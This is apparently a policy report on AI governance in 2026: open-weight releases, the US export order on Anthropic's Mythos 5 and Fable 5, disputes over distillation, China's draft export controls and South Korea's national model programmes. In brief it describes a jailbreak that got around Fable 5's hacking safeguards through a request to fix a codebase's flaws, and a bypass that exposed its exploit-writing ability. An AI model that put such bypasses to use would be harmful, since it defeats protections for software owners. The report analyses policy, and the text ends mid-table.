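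Security teams can also use open models to find flaws in their own software without sending the code to another company. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them rated medium or high severity (IlSoftware.it, *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, 2026). Attackers can run the same search, so defenders benefit more only if they search first and then repair the flaws, which can take much longer than finding them.

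The case for independence became stronger in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Z.ai announced the full release of GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. A hospital or ministry that runs an open model itself does not face this kind of interruption. It still depends on others for chips and better models, but it has time to look for another supplier.

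The case for publishing a model depends on what it can do. For most models, the benefits of openness are large and the additional danger is small. The case is much weaker for a model that gives substantial help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the developer cannot undo the release.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai faced this problem with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through post-training. The new model's ability to find and exploit software flaws "developed faster than we expected", according to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws.

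The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work.

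Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, as planned. The licence lets people use, change and sell the model, but some businesses that sell access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a certain level. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without this condition.

The delay set a useful precedent because Z.ai publicly accepted that a model's abilities can be a reason to wait. But the concession was small, since Z.ai waited only about three days longer than Moonshot, which took 11 days to publish K3's weights and did not give safety as a reason. Two weeks may be enough to warn the owners of some vulnerable software, but not for all of them to repair it. Users can also train away any safeguards that Z.ai added in that time. The security review is potentially more important because it continues after release, although it covers only businesses that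 are large enough and obey the licence.

### Proposals for tiered control

Z.ai's delay was a company's decision. Several Chinese scholars want the state to decide which models companies may publish. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a scheme with three tiers at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology.** Developers could publish it after filing with the regulator.
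- **Strategic and frontier technology.** Developers would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- **Core technology that affects national security.** Developers could not normally publish it, or could do so only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

Much would depend on which models the government restricted. GLM-5.3 would presumably need at least an assessment under Chen's scheme. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that companies may not publish at all. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the condition on vulnerabilities would have prevented the publication of GLM-5.3 and probably most good coding models, including ones that defenders use.

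Since June 2026, China's commerce ministry has also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting the most advanced models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, and officials suggested making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. A Chinese standards body has also begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models.

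Xi's speech in July does not make clear what the government will do. Its slogan, "open source and openness", comes from a 2017 plan, and Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster suggests that Beijing can wait because American developers, who are some months ahead, will probably encounter new dangers first. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks that a major security incident could change the government's mind.

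The tiered schemes are still proposals. The law requires model filing for services open to the public in China, but not for publishing weights. The commerce ministry's draft export list of October 2026 exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the new controls as "not the end of open weight". But Webster has little doubt that the government could stop a particular release without a new law, which implies that officials considered the risks of publishing K3 acceptable.

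## Washington and Beijing restrict access to models

Chips have to be shipped, so customs officers can stop them at the border. A model can leave a country as a file of weights, or foreigners can use it over the internet while it stays on its developer's servers. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of weights as well as chips. Both governments went further in 2026, when Washington treated the mere use of two American models as an export and Beijing proposed export licences for China's strongest models.

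### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

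Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

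Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe a more serious problem, in which a bypass gave access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence, though the company had an interest in playing the problem down.

The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models running.

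The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. His explanation does not make clear whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous flaw or officials had decided that the flaw mattered less than they first thought.

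Lutnick based the order on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lifting the order did not settle that question, which also affects the November rule on renting chips abroad.

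Foreign developers took advantage of the interruption. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the market's reply. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the order could have affected only when Z.ai released the model and how it promoted it.

### The dispute over distillation

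Chinese developers with access to a stronger American model can also improve their own models by training them on its answers, a technique called distillation. This does not require the American model's weights, so controls on exporting weights do not prevent it.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to free-ride on American models, Asia Times reports. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fudan University (2026). By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The two counts may cover different companies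 and periods, so they don't reliably show how fast distillation has grown.

The US government responded mainly with warnings and help for American developers. In an April memorandum, the White House told departments to share intelligence with developers and help them strengthen their defences, but it announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would create a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions against those companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

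The threats grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, warned that Chinese companies engaged in covert, large-scale distillation could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which bars suppliers from providing American technology to listed companies without a licence. The administration had earlier considered listing Chinese laboratories because of the risks of their open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September American security agencies advised developers to alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers and to share what they learned with one another, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

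Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. American companies do use the technique. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, said it began post-training its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the American complaint is mainly about developers who use false accounts and break the terms of use.

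American companies' own safeguards seem to be working. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters in November that they had slowed both developers, The Business Times reports. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source said Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If that is true, Moonshot does distil American models, though this doesn't show whether distillation made Kimi K3 good.

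Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect updates to existing models first, because distillation supplies material for post-training. He told VOA that limits on renting chips should matter more for new flagship models, which need large pre-training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the government has in recent years mostly used the catalogue for methods of processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, in which China leads the world. It has also used the catalogue in disputes with Washington. In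 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft would prohibit exports of six of the 23 AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, advanced agents for defence and core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. Companies could export the restricted technologies with a licence. The restricted technologies include tools that find software vulnerabilities, designs for some AI and memory chips, and translation systems for China's minority languages, according to Akin's *New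 Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

For companies such as Moonshot, the most important restriction covers the core technology of leading large models, including their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
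- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can concern overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests users send, safety, training efficiency or something else.

The same compute threshold appears in a 2023 American executive order and in California's AI safety law. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed it in early 2025, but no released Chinese model had done so by 20 October 2026. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

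The parameter threshold is easier for Chinese developers to reach because they often build mixture-of-experts models, whose inactive parameters add little to the compute needed for training. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

By this rule, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 160 trillion tokens. If all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters were active, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit on compute alone could therefore miss very large Chinese models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

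Developers could avoid the parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models. Z.ai already says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. The top-ten condition could still cover such a model, but it is vague because the draft does not name a ranking body, and testers often disagree. A cheap model of middling ability might qualify just because many people use it.

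The Straits Times says the parameter and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a category of information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate ground for restriction. On their reading, a model could need a licence because of its size even if its developer trained it only on public text.

### Exemptions, registration and the Manus sale

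The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would therefore not apply to Kimi K3's published weights, but they would cover any training code that Moonshot has kept private. Companies could get automatic licences to publish restricted technology, to use it in computing centres they build and run abroad, or to develop it jointly using foreign resources. The ministry says such exports could in practice go ahead as soon as the company reports them.

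Foreign customers could also use restricted models through apps, websites or programming interfaces (which let one program send requests to another) without an export licence. The ministry told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer who receives only a model's answers does not receive its weights or code. The exemption also covers lightweight versions that run on a phone or computer.

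The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. They must register transfers of ownership, permission for foreigners to use Chinese technology, and changes that put the technology under foreign ownership or control. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Registration, which is not a licence, lets the government see what companies export before it decides what to control.

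The duty to register changes of control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025. China's commerce ministry reviewed the sale, which was then reversed because of a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. ChinaTalk expects similar sales to need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company has moved abroad. Beijing could then block them under export law as well as through a security review.

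Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later Akin still described the proposed scope as unsettled. On 30 November the commerce ministry announced export controls on certain legged robots, separate from the AI catalogue (Global Times, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*, 2026). The ministries had apparently not issued a final AI list by early December, so companies had to register exports but did not yet need licences under the proposed thresholds.

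### Three cases under the draft

An unpublished successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3 with at least 2.8 trillion parameters would exceed the parameter threshold, so its compute and ranking would not matter. Whether Moonshot needed a licence would depend on how it offered the model abroad.

| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers' requests from servers in China | Not a technology export |
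| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
| Runs the model in its own computing centre abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Sells the weights privately to a foreign company | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

Training abroad is harder to classify. Moonshot rents foreign processors, and it presumably has to send source code and training methods out of China to train on them. Both count as core technology, so the company might need a licence before the model is finished. The automatic licences cover computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and joint research using foreign resources. Renting servers does not clearly fit either category.

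The next model has one trillion parameters and used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which are half and a fifth of the respective numerical thresholds. The developer could sell the weights abroad without a licence unless the model ranked in the global top ten on a relevant measure or fell under another item on the list, such as the item on important data. The ranking counts at the time of export, so a model that needs a licence because of its rank might not need one a few months later, if rivals have overtaken it.

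Finally, a bank in Jakarta sends requests to Moonshot's unpublished successor model through a programming interface. If the model runs in China, neither the bank nor Moonshot needs a Chinese export licence. If Moonshot runs it in Singapore, the bank's use is still exempt, but moving the model there is an export. By contrast, the American order in June would have required a licence just for the bank to use Fable 5.

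### Safety, commerce and strategy

The American safety argument is plausible, because a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them could do real damage if its safeguards failed. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, say the argument deserves a fair hearing. A wish to protect American business is unlikely to explain the order, since it took a leading American company's best products off the market.

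The order treated users differently by nationality. It did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a Canadian one. A worldwide restriction makes some sense if Chinese or Russian spies can pose as customers from other countries, but they could also pose as Americans. The order fits an attempt to keep a powerful capability in American hands better than it fits a finding that the models were unsafe to sell.

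Commercial reasons are clearer in the dispute over distillation, where Bessent spoke of American intellectual property. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. But Washington has not always put security first, and the threat of listing is also a bargaining tool. In 2025 an American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List as a security risk, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

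China's commerce ministry says its export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Those aims fit the ban on exporting tools that write malicious code and the licences for tools that find vulnerabilities, but they do not explain the controls on chip designs or solar panels. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say the controls are also meant to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

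The treatment of open models is the strongest evidence that safety is not the main purpose of the large-model controls. A company can get an automatic licence to publish weights but not to sell them privately, even though a private seller knows its customer and can set conditions by contract. The ranking condition also suits a safety rule poorly, because a model could need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world. Both choices make more sense if Beijing wants to keep valuable technology from rivals while preserving the influence that Chinese companies gain from open release.

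Chinese officials may see little conflict between these aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed. Export decisions will therefore probably depend on a customer's diplomatic ties as well as the danger of the technology.

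Licensing decisions would be better evidence of each government's motives than official explanations. If Beijing delays a model's publication because tests show that it helps hackers, then allows it once the developer fixes the problem, the reason is probably safety. If it approves dangerous models for friendly countries and refuses harmless ones to rivals, strategy is more likely. In Washington, a published technical standard for dangerous capabilities would suggest a concern for safety if it applied to every developer and also barred sales of unsafe models to American customers. Blacklistings that follow the state of trade talks would suggest strategy.

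There is little evidence from China so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This speed suggests that registration involves little or no new safety testing, though the companies or regulators may have tested the models beforehand.

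## State-backed national models

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave other governments a new argument for funding their own models. Several Asian governments were already doing so. Governments with such programmes have to decide who pays, who gets the chips, how to choose the firms, how much foreign material a "domestic" model may contain, and who will use the result. South Korea has made unusually explicit choices on these questions and has changed several of them since 2025.

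### South Korea's elimination contest

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build national foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt). The teams were led by Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (part of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. The state provides chips and data, tests the models in three rounds and drops teams along the way. It will choose two finalists in mid-February 2027 and support them until the end of that year, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The goal is at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models from the previous six months, so it rises as foreign developers improve.

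The first round ended in a dispute over what counts as a Korean model. Outside developers noticed that the image encoder in Naver's model, which turns images into a form the model can process, had almost the same weights as the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder, but argued that this was a standard, replaceable part and that it had built the core language model itself.

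The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January 2026, even though its score was high enough to advance. Teams could use published designs and open-source code, but they had to train their own weights from scratch. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low.

The ministry's rule is easier to check than a judgment about which parts of a model matter, and it makes firms learn to build every part themselves. It is less relevant to the risk of losing access to foreign technology, since Alibaba could not take back an encoder that Naver had already downloaded.

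After losing two teams, the ministry filled the gap in February with the start-up Motif Technologies. Motif was eliminated in the second round, and the ministry rejected its appeal in September. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain.

Officials have also changed the tests between rounds. They added trials by ordinary users in the second round. In October they were still discussing the criteria for the third with the three competing firms. The ministry plans to have the firms confirm in writing that they understand the final rules.

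### The frontier programme

The contest gives each firm about 1,000 AI processors (graphics processing units, or GPUs). Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, says the ministry began to doubt this scale in April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. In 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다*, Ryu explained that companies and experts told the ministry over the next two months that competition had moved to another level. The ministry decided to keep the contest and add a separate frontier programme, in which the government would invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion).

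The September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). That is 385 million won (about $290,000) per chip, presumably including servers and networks. Another 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, and 25 billion won would pay to train specialists.

The ministry wants more chips in one place because they would shorten training runs. By a rough calculation, 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about eight and a half months to match the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the largest Chinese training runs known by October 2026. Ten thousand would need less than four weeks, and the newer chips should be faster still. A Korean developer with that much compute would probably find data and experience harder to get than chips.

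The ministry first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. Other companies, including start-ups, can now apply too, because giving 10,000 chips to so few firms would invite accusations of favouritism, as science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October (서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*). The government will also take shares instead of giving grants, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

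Private investors are supposed to match the state's money. Ryu spoke of a comparable sum, while an opposition lawmaker put the private share at 11 trillion won and worried that companies would feel pressured to contribute. As of October, the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special company for the project or seriously considered admitting foreign investors.

Ryu thinks matching the richest American companies is unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to China's best open models. The ministry planned to invite applications in December, choose where to invest as early as February 2027 and start development in March.

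That schedule opens the new competition before the old one has finished. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer a successful frontier model to the contest winners' models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University fears the two programmes will pay for the same datasets twice. The ministry replies that the contest models will spread AI through industry, while the frontier model will handle harder problems and cyber threats. This division would make sense if the contest models were much cheaper to run, but it does not settle whether the state should keep paying to develop both.

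### The December vote

The money is to come from a new Future Fund, which collects extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. In effect, taxes on the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix sell to companies such as Nvidia will help the state buy Nvidia's processors.

According to 송, in *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능*, opposition members of the budget committee promised in November to make deep cuts to the 4.7 trillion won, which they called support for particular groups. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December after a late agreement between the main parties. It kept the fund but lowered the share of spending that the government can change without parliament's approval from 30% to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

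Parliament also cut the fund's project spending by 6.4 trillion won. According to Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026), much of the reduction came from moving 11 projects, including child allowances and marriage and birth grants, to other budgets, so it was not mainly a cut to AI.

The frontier programme seems to have kept almost all of its proposed funding. The approved budget provides 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion won, which officials and the press have rounded to either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion. The ministry's short summary of the final budget does not mention the programme, so a small cut is possible.

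### Who will use Korean models

Bae admits that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and wants the contest to produce national models that people choose to use, not just ones that score well.

The government is creating some of the demand itself. On 15 December, teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will launch "AI for all", a set of public chatbots plus agents that connect with government systems, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The services will be free, and providers have to use domestic models for at least half of them, according to Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*. The government plans to spend 250 billion won on the project in 2027, including rent for about 2,000 B200s. Officials expect this to be enough for 10 million daily users, which works out at about 25,000 won (less than $20)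 per user for the year.

Nobody has to use these services, but the rule on domestic models gives Korean developers customers they did not have to compete for. The rule could also hide poor quality. If people use a free public chatbot but keep paying for a foreign one for difficult work, high user numbers will not mean that the Korean models are competitive.

### The June order as an argument

Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned on 31 August that controls on the best foreign models could return at any time. Ha cited the American order on Mythos 5 and argued that unequal access to leading models could create gaps between countries' capabilities (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha was less sure about the contest and wanted the council to review whether it was still viable.

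Bae had already used the order to support a smaller project, a cybersecurity model he announced in July. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data, and it is due by the end of 2026 (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). The case for a domestic model is strongest in cybersecurity, because an agency defending a power grid may not be able to wait for a foreign government to restore its tools, whereas a hospital can manage with a worse chatbot for 18 days.

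Officials were already planning the frontier programme when the order was issued. The ministry's review began in April, and a lawmaker dated the first budget draft to 29 May, two weeks before the order. The order gave officials a better argument for the programme.

A Korean model would also remove only one form of dependence. Most of the money for frontier models will buy American-designed chips, which Washington can restrict too. Korean companies can already download China's best open models. Building a model that only matches them would still give Korea knowledge of what went into its training, the skill to build the next one, and some insurance in case China stops publishing its best work, which China's draft export controls would make easier.

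Singh and Sengupta's model of sovereign AI gives a way to think about how much dependence to accept. Besides buying control over AI, a government chooses its openness to foreign technology, O, from 0 (none) to 1. The benefits of openness taper off, following g·ln(1 + kO), while the cost of being exposed to foreign suppliers rises steadily, as pO. If α is the weight the government puts on control and λ its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is

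O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k,

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, raising λp from 0.6 to 1 lowers the best level from 0.58 to 0.25. A shock like the June order could have that effect by making exposure look more costly. The numbers are only illustrations. The formula also treats control and openness as separate purchases, whereas a country that builds on a foreign model gains time and money at the price of some control.

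### Four other ways to do it

India subsidises computing for many developers instead of running an elimination contest. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years. Private operators supply the GPUs and the state pays part of the rent, which brought the price for approved users down to about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one from the French company Mistral, but in February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

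By offering cheap computing, the state can support many firms without having to guess which one will win. But a subsidy for making models does not create users for them. Singh and Sengupta warn that India may end up with national inputs, such as public computing and locally built models, but no lasting control over how the models behave after updates.

Japan's government has subsidised computing for domestic model developers since February 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In late 2025 it was preparing to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years on a large domestic model that could also control robots. Such a model suits Japanese industry better than a general chatbot would, because the country's factories hold data on machines and movement that American and Chinese developers cannot collect from the internet. A separate package from 2024, which Buzna values at $65 billion,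 focuses on data centres, supercomputers and chipmaking. Japan may be weaker on demand, since only about a quarter of its firms actively use AI.

Japan has been less strict than South Korea about the origins of the models it funds. Rakuten's state-funded model turned out to be based on a DeepSeek model and would have failed the Korean rule by a much wider margin than Naver's did.

Taiwan's $3 billion plan is mainly for infrastructure, and Buzna reports that political disputes and budget delays have slowed important projects. Taiwan also has a public language model, TAIDE, which researchers began in 2023 and built on Meta's Llama. TAIDE was meant to write traditional Chinese and reflect Taiwanese usage, since mainland models carry Beijing's political restrictions, and an American base model was good enough for that.

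Singapore has gone furthest in building on other developers' models. In December 2023 it announced a S$70 million ($52 million) programme for regional language models. That is about a quarter of the Takshashila Institution's estimate of the cost of training one leading open-weight model, so training a comparable one from scratch was hardly feasible. AI Singapore has based versions of its SEA-LION model on Google's Gemma and, since November 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen, which already handled many Asian languages.

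Singapore is partly protected because it can switch base models. If Alibaba stops publishing its models, or the US government objects to their use, AI Singapore can move its language data and tests to another base. It would lose some work but not the whole project. Its position is much weaker if it wants a frontier model or needs to know exactly how the base was trained. South Korea is spending far more to get both, and may not get a frontier model.

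### One government in several roles

South Korea's science ministry gives the competing firms chips, decides which of them stay in the competition and funds public services that use domestic models. The state will soon own shares in at least one developer. The same ministry is responsible for the country's AI law.

These roles can conflict. Suppose tests show shortly before launch that the frontier model can help people attack computer networks. A regulator should be willing to delay it, but the government would also be the investor that loses money, the customer waiting for the model and the sponsor that has to explain the delay to parliament. Bae has told lawmakers that failure could seriously affect the whole economy and that the programme must succeed. A private company might face similar commercial pressure, but its regulator would have no stake in the launch.

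Officials and contestants also know each other well. Bae ran LG AI Research before becoming minister, and Ha led an AI centre at Naver's cloud business. Neither career is evidence of bias, and Naver lost while Ha was the president's AI secretary. But the ministry has invited criticism by keeping no minutes of some meetings on the frontier programme and by letting lawmakers read the draft budget without publishing it. The lower limit on changes to the fund's spending gives parliament somewhat more control over the money, but not over safety decisions.

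The contest can discourage precautions. Three firms of similar ability are competing for two places with about 1,000 chips each. This resembles the 2013 race model, in which close rivals have the most to gain from taking fewer precautions. If safety doesn't count towards the score, a firm that uses a tenth of its chips for safety research has only about 900 left to improve its score. Concentrating resources on one frontier developer would remove that domestic pressure, but the developer would still face comparison with Chinese models.

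Local control can also make testing easier. Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards on their models that block many requests security testers need to make, and a foreign institute needs the company's permission, and perhaps its government's, to have them removed. The South Korean state could require its own developer to hand over the model without safeguards, along with its training records and earlier versions. Testers could then look for dangerous abilities as they emerge and ask for changes before release.

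Open-weight Chinese models already allow part of this, but outsiders cannot inspect all of their training data or delay their publication. A government that invests in a developer could secure the right to do both in its contract.

A state might use its access to a national model for purposes other than the intended one. The planned Korean cybersecurity model, for example, has to find weaknesses to defend against them, and the same skill is useful for attack. If a state builds such a model partly because foreign companies restrict theirs, it has a motive to keep its own restrictions light, at least for its own agencies.

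### Money and conditions for safety

India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, originally budgeted about 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) for "Safe and Trusted AI", only 0.2% of the total, compared with roughly 44% for computing. The safety money supports projects such as detecting bias and deepfakes. The programme does not make access to chips conditional on passing a safety test.

Singapore spends proportionally more on AI safety, though through a separate body. Its S$50 million Digital Trust Centre, founded in 2022, has housed the country's AI safety institute since 2024. The centre also works on privacy and other subjects, so not all of the money goes to AI safety, but the total is not far below the budget for the language models. Singapore also avoids some of South Korea's conflict of interest by keeping the testers separate from the model builders.

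South Korea's 2027 budget proposal included security models, automated defences, detection of AI-assisted hacking, and research on problems such as deepfake crime. These measures protect people from misuse of AI in general, but they do not check whether the state's own models could help an attacker or escape control.

Safety is not yet clearly part of how the ministry chooses firms. In October, officials discussing the third round spoke of getting an excellent model and helping the country's AI industry. The criteria were not final, so the ministry may still add safety tests.

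The frontier programme is the better opportunity to set safety conditions, because the state will be negotiating an investment and had not fixed its terms by October. The state could require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, run by a body that does not answer to the science ministry. It could also reserve some of the chips for safety researchers. A tenth of them would be about as many as each team in the contest now has for all its work.

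## How China regulates AI at home

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to assess a public chatbot's safety and make a filing with the government before launching it. The checks cover in detail what a model may write but barely cover its capabilities. Dangerous capabilities have featured more in Chinese policy papers since 2024, but few binding rules have followed.

### One chatbot, step by step

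Filing applies to generative AI services for the Chinese public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every general chatbot. A start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot would meet these binding rules and one voluntary standard, roughly in this order:

| Step | Rule behind it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review of the project | Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Research ethics, possibly including dangerous capability |
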